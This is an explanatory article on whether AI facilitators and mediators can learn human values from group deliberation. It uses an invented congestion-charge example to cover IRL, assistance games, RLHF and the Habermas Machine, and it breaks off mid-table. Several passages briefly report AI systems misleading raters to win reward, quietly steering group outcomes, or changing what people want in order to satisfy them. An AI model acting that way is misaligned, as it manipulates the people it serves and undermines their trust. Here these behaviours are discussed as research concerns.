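# Can AI Learn Human Values from Group Deliberation?

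## What would it mean for an AI to learn values from a discussion?

Researchers have built AI systems that help groups discuss shared decisions. These systems ask members questions, summarise what they write and draft statements that most of them can accept. In the process, they collect a lot of information about what the members care about, and some researchers hope it could guide decisions the group never discussed. Whether it could depends partly on what "learning values" means, and people use the phrase in several ways.

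In an invented example, five residents of a city meet online to discuss whether drivers should pay a charge to enter the centre at busy hours, and an AI runs the discussion. Ines supports the charge because of the air her children breathe, and Tomas supports it because his bus sits in traffic. Gwen is undecided. Colin opposes it because he thinks it would fall hardest on people with low wages who have to drive to work, while Ruth opposes it because she dislikes new taxes, whoever pays them. An AI that only counted votes would treat Colin and Ruth the same. But a discount for low earners might change Colin's mind without changing Ruth's. Ruth might accept the charge if the city cut another local tax by the same amount, but that wouldn't address Colin's concern.

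There are voters like Colin and Ruth in real cities. Hess and Börjesson (2017), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, analysed surveys from Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon in 2011 and from Gothenburg in 2012 and 2013. Residents said how they would vote in a referendum on a congestion charge and rated general statements about taxes, inequality, the environment and pricing. Hess and Börjesson used those ratings to identify four underlying attitudes and estimated how each one affected the vote. Hostility to taxation lowered support in all four cities. Concern for equality lowered it too, although that effect was statistically significant only in Stockholm and Lyon. Hostility to taxation leans right and concern for equality leans left, so people can vote the same way for different political reasons.

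### Preferences, values and the people who discuss them

Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons and are willing to revise their views before a decision. *Deliberation and Development* (2015) describes it as one of the ways a democratic society makes decisions, alongside voting and bargaining. In its guide to public participation, the Scottish Government (2024) lists several hallmarks of deliberation, including giving and taking public reasons, and re-examining and "perhaps" changing preferences. Someone can therefore deliberate well and still keep their original view, as long as a good enough argument could have changed it.

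An AI facilitator is an AI system that supports a group's deliberation by asking questions, moderating, summarising or drafting. An AI mediator is a facilitator that drafts statements meant to win the agreement of people who disagree.

What anyone can learn from a discussion afterwards depends largely on what the facilitator asks for. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) includes transcripts of groups splitting money among charities with the help of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In one transcript, the facilitator asked each member for a top priority in one sentence and an exact split, as three integers adding to 100. It then asked for a missing set of numbers, averaged the proposals to 13/35/52 and told the members to reply "accept" or send another split. A reader of that transcript could learn a lot about what the members would accept, but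 very little about why. In a different session, a facilitator with other instructions picked up on the principle behind one member's figures.

This is the difference between preferences and values. A preference is a person's ranking of particular options; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it the form "A prefers X to Y". For example, Ruth prefers no charge to the charge. A value is a consideration that a person treats as important across many choices and that explains their preferences. Colin's concern for low earners shapes his view of the charge, and would presumably also shape his views on rents or school meals.

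A value system is a person's or group's values together with their relative importance. Importance matters because most choices involve several values at once. Ines may care about low earners as much as Colin does and still put clean air first. In the notes to its human values questionnaire, the European Social Survey (2023) treats the relative importance of values as what guides action. The order can also change with the situation, so a list of Colin's values made on one occasion could mislead. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, give the example of someone who generally ranks freedom above safety but reverses the two in a pandemic.

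People's preferences can change while their values stay the same. Gothenburg introduced its congestion charge in January 2013, and among residents with an opinion, the share in favour rose from 33% before to 50% after. Average answers to the general attitude statements barely changed. (The two surveys drew separate samples, so the comparison is between populations, not individuals.) Hess and Börjesson attribute the rise to people's tendency to accept whatever is already in place. A record of residents' values would have stayed accurate for longer than a record of the 2012 votes, which would have been out of date within a year, but the values alone would not have predicted the rise in support.

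### What exactly might the system learn?

Suppose the residents' session ends and the developer announces that the AI has learned their values. The developer could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the AI can predict what the residents will approve of, that it can state explicitly what they value, or that it can judge new questions as they would.

A forecast of approval predicts which texts the group will accept. The Habermas Machine, probably the best-known AI mediator, uses a personalised reward model to predict how much a particular person would like a text, given something that person wrote. Developers can test a forecast fairly simply by asking members to rank drafts they have not seen and comparing their rankings with the predicted ones. A good score is useful, but a system can achieve it without representing anyone's reasons. For example, it could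 predict that Colin and Ruth will both like the sentence "The council should not introduce the charge in its present form" solely from the fact that both are against the charge.

An explicit account of values is a description that someone can read and dispute, such as a paragraph on each resident or a formal object. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the value system of a whole society as a triple (β, Ω, ≼). The "grounding", ≼, defines the shared meaning of each value. Ω is a set of L value systems built on that grounding, each with its own priorities, and β assigns every person to one of them. In the example, β would assign Colin to a value system that ranks equality high and Ruth to one that ranks low taxes high, while both agree on what makes one policy more equal than another.

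Much depends on that last assumption, and congestion charges give reason to doubt it. Eliasson (2016), in *Is congestion pricing fair?*, used data from four European cities and found that high-income groups pay more in charges than low-income groups, but a smaller share of their income. Two residents could both put fairness first, read the same figures and vote opposite ways. An account that recorded "fairness" for each of them would be accurate but would not explain why they voted differently.

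To show that an explicit account of people's values is right, the developer should first check it with them. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, whose inferred value system looks unlike everyone else's. Her software agent asks her why she upvoted a proposal, and it can show her the values the system inferred from her arguments so that she can correct them. Her agreement would be weak evidence on its own, because people will accept a flattering description of themselves. A harder test is whether the account predicts what would change a person's mind. If it is right that Colin cares about low earners, a discount for them should shift his opinion more than Ruth's.

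Learning values could also mean becoming able to judge new questions as the members would. Suppose that six months later the council considers making buses free and paying for them with a higher income tax on top earners. The five members never discussed this. A system with this ability would expect Colin to lean towards the plan and Ruth to lean against it, even though they voted the same way on the charge. To test for the ability, the developer has to hold some questions back from the system, have the members deliberate on them without it, and compare their verdicts with the system's.

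The system also has to do better than the same model would without any information about these people. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) ran a public platform where AI stand-ins (language models that speak or vote for particular people) joined discussions while their users were away. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that stand-ins wrote on their own opened with the same phrase, even though all but one of the stand-ins had a substantial profile of the user. Low and colleagues cautiously take their results as a sign that the model's own leanings on a topic can shape the opinions it writes in place of the information it has about the user.

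A system can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. An account listing clean air, fairness and low taxes may be accurate and still leave the bus question open. A system might also predict the members' verdicts well without containing any account that a person could read, and then nobody could tell in advance where it would go wrong. To guide decisions the group never discussed, a system must be able to judge new questions, and there is a reasonable argument that it needs people's reasons to do so. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a model that lacks information about why people prefer some options to others is unlikely to extend their preferences to new options in ways they would endorse. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that an ordering of options records what someone chose but has no place for the justification.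 These arguments concern what a good model would need, and experiments are needed to find out whether reasons gathered in a discussion improve the predictions.

### In the session or in the model

"Learn" is also ambiguous about where the information ends up. During the session, the language model behind the facilitator receives the transcript as part of its input, so it can refer back to what Colin said ten minutes earlier. When the session ends, that input is gone and the model itself is unchanged.

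A developer can make what an AI learns from a discussion last longer by saving notes. On Habermolt, each user's AI stand-in interviews them and keeps a free-text document of whatever it judges worth recording, which it consults whenever it joins a new discussion. The notes can last for months and require no training. The user can edit the document, and one edit changes how the stand-in behaves in every discussion it takes part in.

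In training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The results of the residents' discussion can then affect the model's answers to people who never took part. If the model learns something wrong, Colin can't correct its parameters the way he could delete a wrong sentence from a file of notes.

One system can combine the two. The Habermas Machine learned to predict approval in general from data on earlier groups, and it learns about the current group from the opinions and critiques its members submit. So a claim that an AI "learned the residents' values" could mean that the council has a record of five people's views, or that a model with millions of users has shifted slightly towards Colin's views, and evidence of the first doesn't show the second.

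### Why discussion looks like good evidence

An AI could instead learn values from questionnaires, but Liscio and colleagues object that the answers are often incomplete and hypothetical, and don't match how people behave. Observing behaviour isn't enough either, because the values behind an action usually stay implicit. They therefore want to use actions together with the justifications people offer for them, and people offer many justifications in a discussion. Hess and Börjesson needed up to eighteen survey statements and a statistical model to separate opposition to taxes from concern for equality. Colin and Ruth make the difference clear in one sentence each, although their sentences don't show how common either view is.

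People in a discussion also state conditions. Suppose Gwen says she would back the charge if the money went to buses. We learn from this what would change her preference, which we could not learn from her vote. Her condition is a common one. Stockholm respondents gave an average of 5.8 out of 7 to the statement that spending the revenue on public transport would make them more positive about the charge, compared with 3.8 for a discount for low-income drivers.

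People reveal more about their values when they respond to objections. Ines might answer Colin with the first half of Eliasson's finding, that high earners pay more. If Colin replies that the share of income is what counts, he has said which kind of fairness he means. If he drops his opposition instead, it rested on a belief about who pays, and his concern for low earners has not changed. Tomas might ask Ruth whether she would accept the charge if property tax were cut by the same amount. If she says no because the council would never keep the cut in place, then some of the opposition that seemed to come from her dislike of taxes comes from distrust. *Roots of Resistance* (Chen, 2025) found that distrust of public institutions was one of the recurring reasons people opposed New York's congestion charge, though this was an undergraduate project with only five interviews.

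Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, report that studies of deliberative forums consistently find that participants update their views in response to evidence. When Gwen changes her mind, the arguments that did and didn't persuade her are evidence of what she cares about. The DECIDERS Project, which works on public deliberation, quotes an account in which deliberation requires citizens to identify and weigh the values underlying their views and to justify them to others. Liscio and colleagues write that people can often express their values only in concrete situations and that some values emerge along the way, so a person partly discovers in discussion what the system is supposed to learn. This makes discussion richer evidence than a survey, but it also means that whoever asks the questions may influence the answers.

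### Who works on this, and what could go wrong

Three areas of research are relevant to this question. Research on AI mediation is about helping people deliberate and find common ground. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) surveys this work, with the Habermas Machine as its main example. Research on value inference tries to identify the values relevant to a decision, estimate each person's value system and aggregate the results, with public discussions as one source of data. A third area seeks public input into how AI systems behave. An early paper in this area, *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023), proposes using public deliberation to align both powerful institutions and AI with the "will of humanity". It defines this will as every person's considered preferences about possible futures, and leaves open how to combine them into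 a decision.

There are three objections to learning values this way. First, the AI may learn only what people approve of, and not why, in which situations, or what would change their minds. Second, an AI that facilitates the discussion may bias what it learns. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) cites recent studies in which people preferred AI facilitation even as it quietly steered outcomes. Third, the participants may not represent those affected, since five residents with a free evening can hardly speak for every driver, bus passenger and shopkeeper in the city.

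## How does this relate to the usual ways of teaching AI human values?

Researchers who try to teach AI systems human values work on value learning, in which an AI infers what people want or care about from evidence instead of pursuing a fixed goal that a programmer wrote down. The evidence is usually people's behaviour, their interaction with an AI that is trying to help them, or their ratings of an AI's outputs, and rarely a discussion. To learn from any of these sources, discussion included, researchers have to assume something about how people's values affect what they do or say.

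The wider aim is called value alignment, a term researchers use loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers from a literature search that ended in November 2023, and found that definitions were diverse, often shallow and missing from some papers. It defines alignment as an ongoing process between people and AI systems. The main methods treat alignment more narrowly, as an estimation problem in which the AI has to work out a person's goal.

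### Learning from what people do

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the AI learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the AI instead observes what someone does and estimates the reward function that would make those actions sensible. If Tomas takes the bus every morning even though driving would save him ten minutes, an IRL algorithm would infer that something about the bus is worth more to him than the ten minutes.

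This only works if Tomas is reasonably good at getting what he wants. The basic version of IRL assumes that people act optimally. Other versions allow for mistakes, most often through a rule called Boltzmann rationality:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the choice)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", utility measures how good an outcome is for the person, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 Tomas chooses at random, and as β rises he gets closer to always choosing what is best for him. Under this rule his mistakes are random, and the worse a mistake would be for him, the less often he makes it.

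People's mistakes often follow a pattern. Suppose Gwen drives to work only because she hasn't heard of a new express bus. She makes the same mistake every day, so an algorithm that expects random mistakes will infer that she likes driving. In a discussion, Tomas could tell her about the bus, and everyone would find out whether she likes driving.

### Learning from someone who is trying to teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in using IRL for alignment. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that learns someone wants coffee could start wanting coffee itself instead of helping the person get some. The second is that IRL assumes people act efficiently, but efficient behaviour often teaches a robot little. A robot learns less from watching someone make coffee quickly than from someone who explains the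 steps and shows it where the spare supplies are.

Their alternative is now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it observes the human. Because the shared reward depends on what the human wants, both do better when the human teaches the robot and the robot learns.

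Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values each staple at 0.51 and each paperclip at 0.49. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to act only for immediate reward will then estimate that she values staples three times as much as paperclips, and will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Her slightly worse choice leaves her better off overall because it gives the robot much more information about her values.

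Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a robot on a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) also found teaching behaviour in larger problems, using a method that no longer requires the human to be perfectly rational.

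People teach in discussions as well. Colin might talk about a care worker who drives between patients all morning, because her case shows his concern more clearly than his own would. An AI that took the example literally would conclude that he cares mainly about care workers. To interpret it correctly, the AI needs a model of how he chooses his examples. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that in assistance games, what a robot should infer from an action depends on the human's whole policy, meaning what they would have done under each possible goal.

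For years researchers solved only very small assistance games, with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in an environment based on the computer game Minecraft. The assistant has to help a player build a house without knowing which of roughly 10^400 possible houses the player has in mind. In simulation, a model of a human player working alone completed 71% of the house using 200 actions. With the assistant's help, it completed 80% using 158. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm contributed almost nothing. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant. In one case the new assistant built the walls too high, and when the player broke a single block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

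This is good evidence that an AI can learn a complicated goal from a few hints. But a player in this game starts with a complete picture of the house that doesn't change. Gwen has no such picture of the congestion charge she wants, and the discussion is partly meant to help her form one.

### Learning from ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has become the usual way to train chatbots to be helpful. People choose the better of two responses to the same request. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

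To get from comparisons to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two texts, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann rule for a choice between two options, with β included in the scores. The probability that a rater prefers one text depends only on the gap between the two scores. With equal scores, each text has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance, and a gap of two points gives it 88%. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' answers as closely as possible.

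The formula assumes that a single number can represent how good a rater thinks a text is, so any two texts can be compared. It also assumes that the chance of a rater preferring the lower-scored text depends only on the gap in scores and not, for instance, on which text was shown first. If a developer pools several raters' answers and the training data doesn't include who gave which, the model is trained as if one person gave them all.

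Pooling Colin's and Ruth's ratings would hide their disagreement. Suppose draft A offers low earners a discount on the charge, and draft B cuts another local tax by as much as the charge raises. Colin prefers A 88% of the time, and Ruth prefers B 88% of the time. If they rate the pair equally often, A wins half of the comparisons, and the reward model learns that the drafts are equally good, which isn't true for either of them. A personalised reward model, like the one in the Habermas Machine, can avoid this by using something each person wrote as input.

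Laidlaw and colleagues criticise RLHF for other reasons. Raters can mistake an unhelpful response for a helpful one, which rewards an AI for misleading them. Scoring one response at a time also discourages an AI from asking clarifying questions, because a confident answer tends to look better. A facilitator trained this way might summarise Gwen's view neatly when it should have asked her what she meant.

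### Why behaviour cannot separate values from errors

All of these methods assume something about how well people pursue what they want. It would be better to learn this from the evidence too, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to do so.

They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R is what the person wants, and the "planner" p is everything that turns what they want into what they do, including their biases and mistakes. Together these produce the person's policy π, a full description of what they would do in every situation:

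p(R) = π

An observer can at best learn a person's policy π, and must infer both the planner p and the reward function R from it. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore R and always output π. So even someone who could predict a person's every action could not rule out any reward function on that basis.

Some of the pairs that fit are absurd. The person might want nothing and act as they do anyway. They might want only to perform the actions they perform. They might also want the opposite of what they seem to want and fail completely at getting it. When many explanations fit, scientists often choose the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann checked whether that would help here. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe it.

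Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Any pair (p, R) of planner and reward function already contains a description of the policy, since applying p to R produces it. The absurd pairs need hardly anything beyond that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the length, so "she wants this and is fairly sensible" is about as simple as "she wants the reverse and is fairly perverse." Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include details of human bias. Their argument about simplicity depends on choosing a reasonable programming language.

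One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, and Bob has been playing as if he has that pair. She calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same move because she forms a different belief about Bob's hand in each case.

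Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that we could usually find out which it was by watching Alice in other situations. But they say we could do so only because we already assume a lot about how people work. These normative assumptions, as they call them, are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and we cannot get them from observation alone.

A no vote on the congestion charge raises the same problem. A resident might oppose the charge because she dislikes taxes, or because she cares most about clean air and wrongly believes the charge would push traffic past the local school. If she changes her vote after the council publishes a traffic forecast, that suggests she had been mistaken, but only if we assume she read and believed the forecast.

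### Why reasons help without solving the problem

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that we could learn what Alice wants from how she reached her decision. If she considered the odds of Bob holding certain cards, she was probably playing for money. We can't read the residents' reasoning directly, but they can describe it, which helps us distinguish between explanations that fit the same vote. In the school example, one sentence about traffic would reveal both the value and the belief, and someone could then check the belief.

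Someone who installs solar panels may care about sustainability, saving money, both or neither, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) therefore also uses the reasons people write down, and gives those reasons priority when they conflict with the choices. This draws on the philosophical view that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deciding, so a person's values should show up in how they explain a considered choice.

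But speech is also behaviour, so a full description of a person's behaviour would include everything they would say. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to that description as much as to one that leaves speech out. They also give reasons not to rely entirely on people's accounts of themselves. People have blind spots about their own biases, and the order of survey questions can change what they say about their values. In one set of experiments, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

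To learn from reasons, an AI still needs a normative assumption, such as that people mostly mean what they say and have some insight into why they chose as they did. This is far more believable than the assumption that everyone votes optimally, and people already assume it about each other whenever they talk. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests another assumption, that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, so an AI should give more weight to decisions they made after longer deliberation. If that is right, Gwen's view at the end of the session is better evidence of her values than her view at the start, provided that the discussion informed her and didn't just wear her down.

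### How much does one remark tell us?

We can treat a remark as evidence by using Bayes' rule:

P(values | utterance) ∝ P(utterance | values, audience, facilitator) × P(values)

P(values) is how likely each explanation of the person's values was before they spoke. The other term on the right is how likely they would be to make this remark if that explanation were true, given who was listening and what the facilitator had asked. We multiply the two for each explanation, then scale the results to add up to 100%.

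Suppose a sixth resident, Marta, joins the discussion, and the AI is told only that she would vote no. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to her thinking the charge is unfair to people on low wages and 0.5 to her disliking new taxes. Marta then says she would accept the charge if it paid for buses. The AI estimates a probability of 0.6 that someone concerned about fairness would say this, because low earners use buses, and 0.05 that someone opposed to taxes would. Multiplying each estimate by 0.5 gives 0.30 for fairness and 0.025 for opposition to taxes, so the probability that Marta's objection is about fairness rises to 0.30 / 0.325, or about 92%.

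If 30% of the people who dislike taxes would say the same thing to look reasonable in front of their neighbours, their figure rises to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The probability that Marta is mainly concerned about fairness then falls to 0.30 out of 0.45, or 67%, even though her words haven't changed. The result also depends on how common each motive is to begin with. In a city where only one in five no voters is mainly concerned about fairness, opposition to taxes would be the likelier explanation for the same remark if people were speaking to impress.

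| Fairness before she speaks | Chance of the remark if fairness | Chance of the remark if anti-tax | Fairness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% |

The numbers are invented, but any AI that interprets Marta's remark relies on something like them. If it notes that she "cares about fairness", it has in effect assumed that few people say such things for show. Both 0.05 and 0.30 are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because they describe how people get from what they want to what they say. They also depend on the facilitator's question. If the facilitator had just asked whether money for buses would change anyone's mind, a person who dislikes taxes would find it easier to agree politely, and Marta's yes would be weaker evidence than if she had raised the idea herself.

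The formula also divides probability only among the explanations the AI considers. Marta may simply want a better bus to work. If the AI gives that explanation a starting probability of 20% and the other two 40% each, and assumes that someone who wants a better bus would make the remark with probability 0.6, then fairness ends at 63% instead of 92%, even if no one speaks for show. To help tell these explanations apart, the AI could ask whether she would still accept the charge if the new buses ran only on the other side of the city.

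### What changes when there are several people?

In an assistance game with one human, the human never gains by misleading the robot, because both receive the same reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for later work the case of several people with competing goals, where a person can gain by lying. Suppose an AI asks the five original residents how much the charge would benefit or harm them, and recommends it if the total is above zero. Ines says +3, Tomas +2, Gwen 0, and Colin and Ruth −2 each, so the total is +1 and the AI recommends the charge. If Ruth says −5 instead, the total is −2 and the AI doesn't recommend the charge, as she wanted.

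Gibbard's theorem, a result in voting theory, shows roughly that any procedure that allows three or more outcomes and doesn't let one person decide everything will sometimes reward someone for misrepresenting what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) explores a partial solution. Several people first choose between options while a robot watches, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Misleading the robot is less attractive because anyone who picks a worse option to fool it has to live with that option. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020) showed that if people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions, each of them does best by acting honestly.

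A discussion offers much less protection against pretending, because it's much easier to say something than to live with it. Marta could say she would accept the charge if it paid for buses, then vote no anyway. But her neighbours can question her, and she may care what they think if they catch her pretending. An audience therefore gives people a reason to pretend but also makes pretending riskier, and an AI can't assume that either effect outweighs the other.

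Even if everyone is honest, somebody has to decide how to combine their views, and developers who train a reward model can make that decision without noticing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a proof that the usual way of pooling ratings in RLHF is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an option earns a point each time someone ranks it above another option. Suppose the residents compare three plans. Plan A is a charge that pays for buses, plan B is a charge with a discount for low earners and a matching tax cut, and plan C is no charge. Ines, Tomas and Gwen rank them A, B, C, while Colin and Ruth rank them B, C, A. Plan B wins with seven points, ahead of A with six and C with two, although three of the five residents put A first. The winner can also depend on which options the developer includes. If nobody had asked about plan C, A would have beaten B by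 three votes to two.

Another response is to stop looking for one score for the whole group. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* defines a society's value system and presents an algorithm for learning one. People compare pairs of behaviours, both overall and on each value separately. The algorithm uses the comparisons on each value to learn what the group means by it, and the overall comparisons to learn how much weight each cluster of like-minded people gives it. It has to balance how closely the clusters match individuals against how distinct the clusters are from one another. The paper uses comparisons rather than traces of people's behaviour because a reward function learned from traces may separate the best behaviour from the rest but fail to rank the rest. That ranking matters in politics, where people often have to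 choose between compromises that none of them thinks is best.

The algorithm learns from several people but not from anything they say, and its tests used synthetic decision problems. The Minecraft assistant also learned from actions in the game rather than from conversation. Both show how an AI might represent goals, but neither shows that an AI can learn those goals from an argument between neighbours.

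### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

So far, most of these methods treat people's preferences as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that this is a mistake because people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences should be treated as evidence about those values and reasons, not as the target.

The paper argues that people sometimes have no preference to find. Ines might be unable to say whether a large improvement in air quality would justify a serious cost to a few low earners. She isn't indifferent, because if she were, making the charge slightly cheaper would lead her to favour it. A reward model gives each option a single number, so it has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal, and all three results would misdescribe her. The paper suggests modelling her decision in stages. She first judges the options by each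 value separately, then tries to weigh the values against each other, which may fail, and only then decides.

Another argument is that the ratings developers collect often aren't preferences. When a company asks raters which response is more helpful, they judge the responses against a standard of helpfulness and may not want either one for themselves. The paper gives the example of asking people whether they would enjoy an AI that could generate copyrighted stories. Many might say yes and still think, all things considered, that nobody should build it. Adding up their answers would show how much they would enjoy the AI, but little about whether they think building it is right.

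*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people's preferences partly form during their interactions with AI. If an AI's only goal is to satisfy the preferences people express, it can succeed either by helping them get what they want or by changing what they want, and both score the same. A facilitator has plenty of opportunity to change what people want.

There is still a reasonable case for keeping preferences, partly because they are easier to check than values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself accepts that a reward function can work well for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade time against comfort. It also accepts that reward functions are compact, whereas a list of every comparison a person might make would be enormous and give little guidance on a new choice.

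There is also a theoretical argument, which relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, the AI's preferences do too, and the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Then the AI must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

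This would be a strong argument for preferences as the target if the theorem's conditions held. But Ines's preferences violate one of the axioms because she can't rank some of the options. The theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs about what is likely to happen, and the residents disagree about who would pay most of the charge. Discussion might bring their beliefs closer together, but the theorem doesn't apply until they agree. It also doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because a fair judge would imagine having an equal chance of being anyone.

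*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, rather than with combined preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate these standards. They might not agree, but the paper replies that people can often each use their own AI, that principles are easier to agree on than a ranking of every outcome, and that an AI could follow the norms people would agree to if they did negotiate. The first reply doesn't help the residents, who share one city and will have one charge or none. The third brings back the problem of estimation, because someone has to predict what Colin and Ruth would agree to, and the best evidence for that is their preferences and the reasons they give.

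## What does an AI that writes group statements learn about the group?

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that takes a paragraph from each member of a divided group and drafts a statement the members can accept. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). The machine grew out of an earlier system by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, 2022).

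In one example from the 2022 paper, three participants gave their opinions on speed limits. The first was happy with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones reduced and better enforced. The second thought the limits were mainly fine. The third wanted lower limits because slower driving would cut pollution, fuel use and deaths. The AI wrote that current limits were appropriate, and proposed stricter enforcement near schools and teaching drivers how speed affects fuel use and pollution. It did not adopt the third participant's call for lower limits, but it included some of their reasons in the proposal to teach drivers, which none of the three had made. The AI clearly learned something from what the participants wrote, and the experiments give a fairly good idea of what it learned.

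### From private opinions to a group statement

The members of a group never talk to each other. Each deals only with the AI, much as a human mediator might meet the two sides of a dispute in separate rooms. Groups usually had five members, and each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average was 65 words, and people typically gave a reason as well as a position.
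2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements from the question and the opinions.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A social choice rule (a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one) picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The members rank these themselves, and the same rule picks the group's favourite.
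6. Each member privately writes a critique of that favourite.
7. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the earlier favourite, and the members rank those too.
8. The members choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The machine therefore simulates one kind of election to decide which statements the members see, and the members vote in another. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences in the simulated election instead of asking for them.

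If the five residents used this system to discuss the congestion charge, they couldn't question or answer each other, so the AI would learn less than it could from a real conversation. It would have one opinion and one critique from each of them. Still, Colin's objection to a draft might show what he cares about more clearly than his opening paragraph did.

### How DeepMind trained the two models

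Both models started as versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The one that drafts statements has 70 billion parameters, and the reward model has 1.4 billion.

Bakker and colleagues trained their system in a loop, which they ran twice. People wrote opinions, the model drafted statements, and the same people rated each statement from 1 to 7 for how much they agreed with it and, separately, for its quality. The researchers then trained the drafting model further on the statements with an average quality rating of 6 or more. They ignored agreement at this stage because they wanted the reward model to have drafts with different positions to choose between. The 2024 version learned from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions.

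The reward model learned from the agreement ratings. In 2022 each person rated six statements on a question, which makes 15 pairs, and the researchers discarded the ties. For each remaining pair, the model received the question, that person's written opinion and the two statements, and had to give the preferred statement the higher score. The score has the form

score = r(question, one member's opinion, statement)

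Tessler and colleagues used people's rankings instead of their ratings, and fitted the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use for chatbots. If Colin writes about care workers who have to drive and Ruth writes about taxes, the model could predict that a discount for low earners would appeal more to Colin than to Ruth. If both write only "I'm against the charge", the model receives the same input for each and has to make the same prediction.

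People's ratings are also noisy. Participants in 2022 rated every statement twice, and Bakker and colleagues dropped those whose two sets of ratings differed too much. That left 1,028 of the 1,524 people (67%) in the training data. The dropped participants may not have been paying attention, but some may have been unsure what they thought, like Gwen, and the model learned nothing from them.

### How the simulated election works

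Suppose the machine has written three drafts for the residents. Draft A backs the charge, draft B backs a one-year trial, and draft C rejects the charge. The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines and Tomas | A | B | C |
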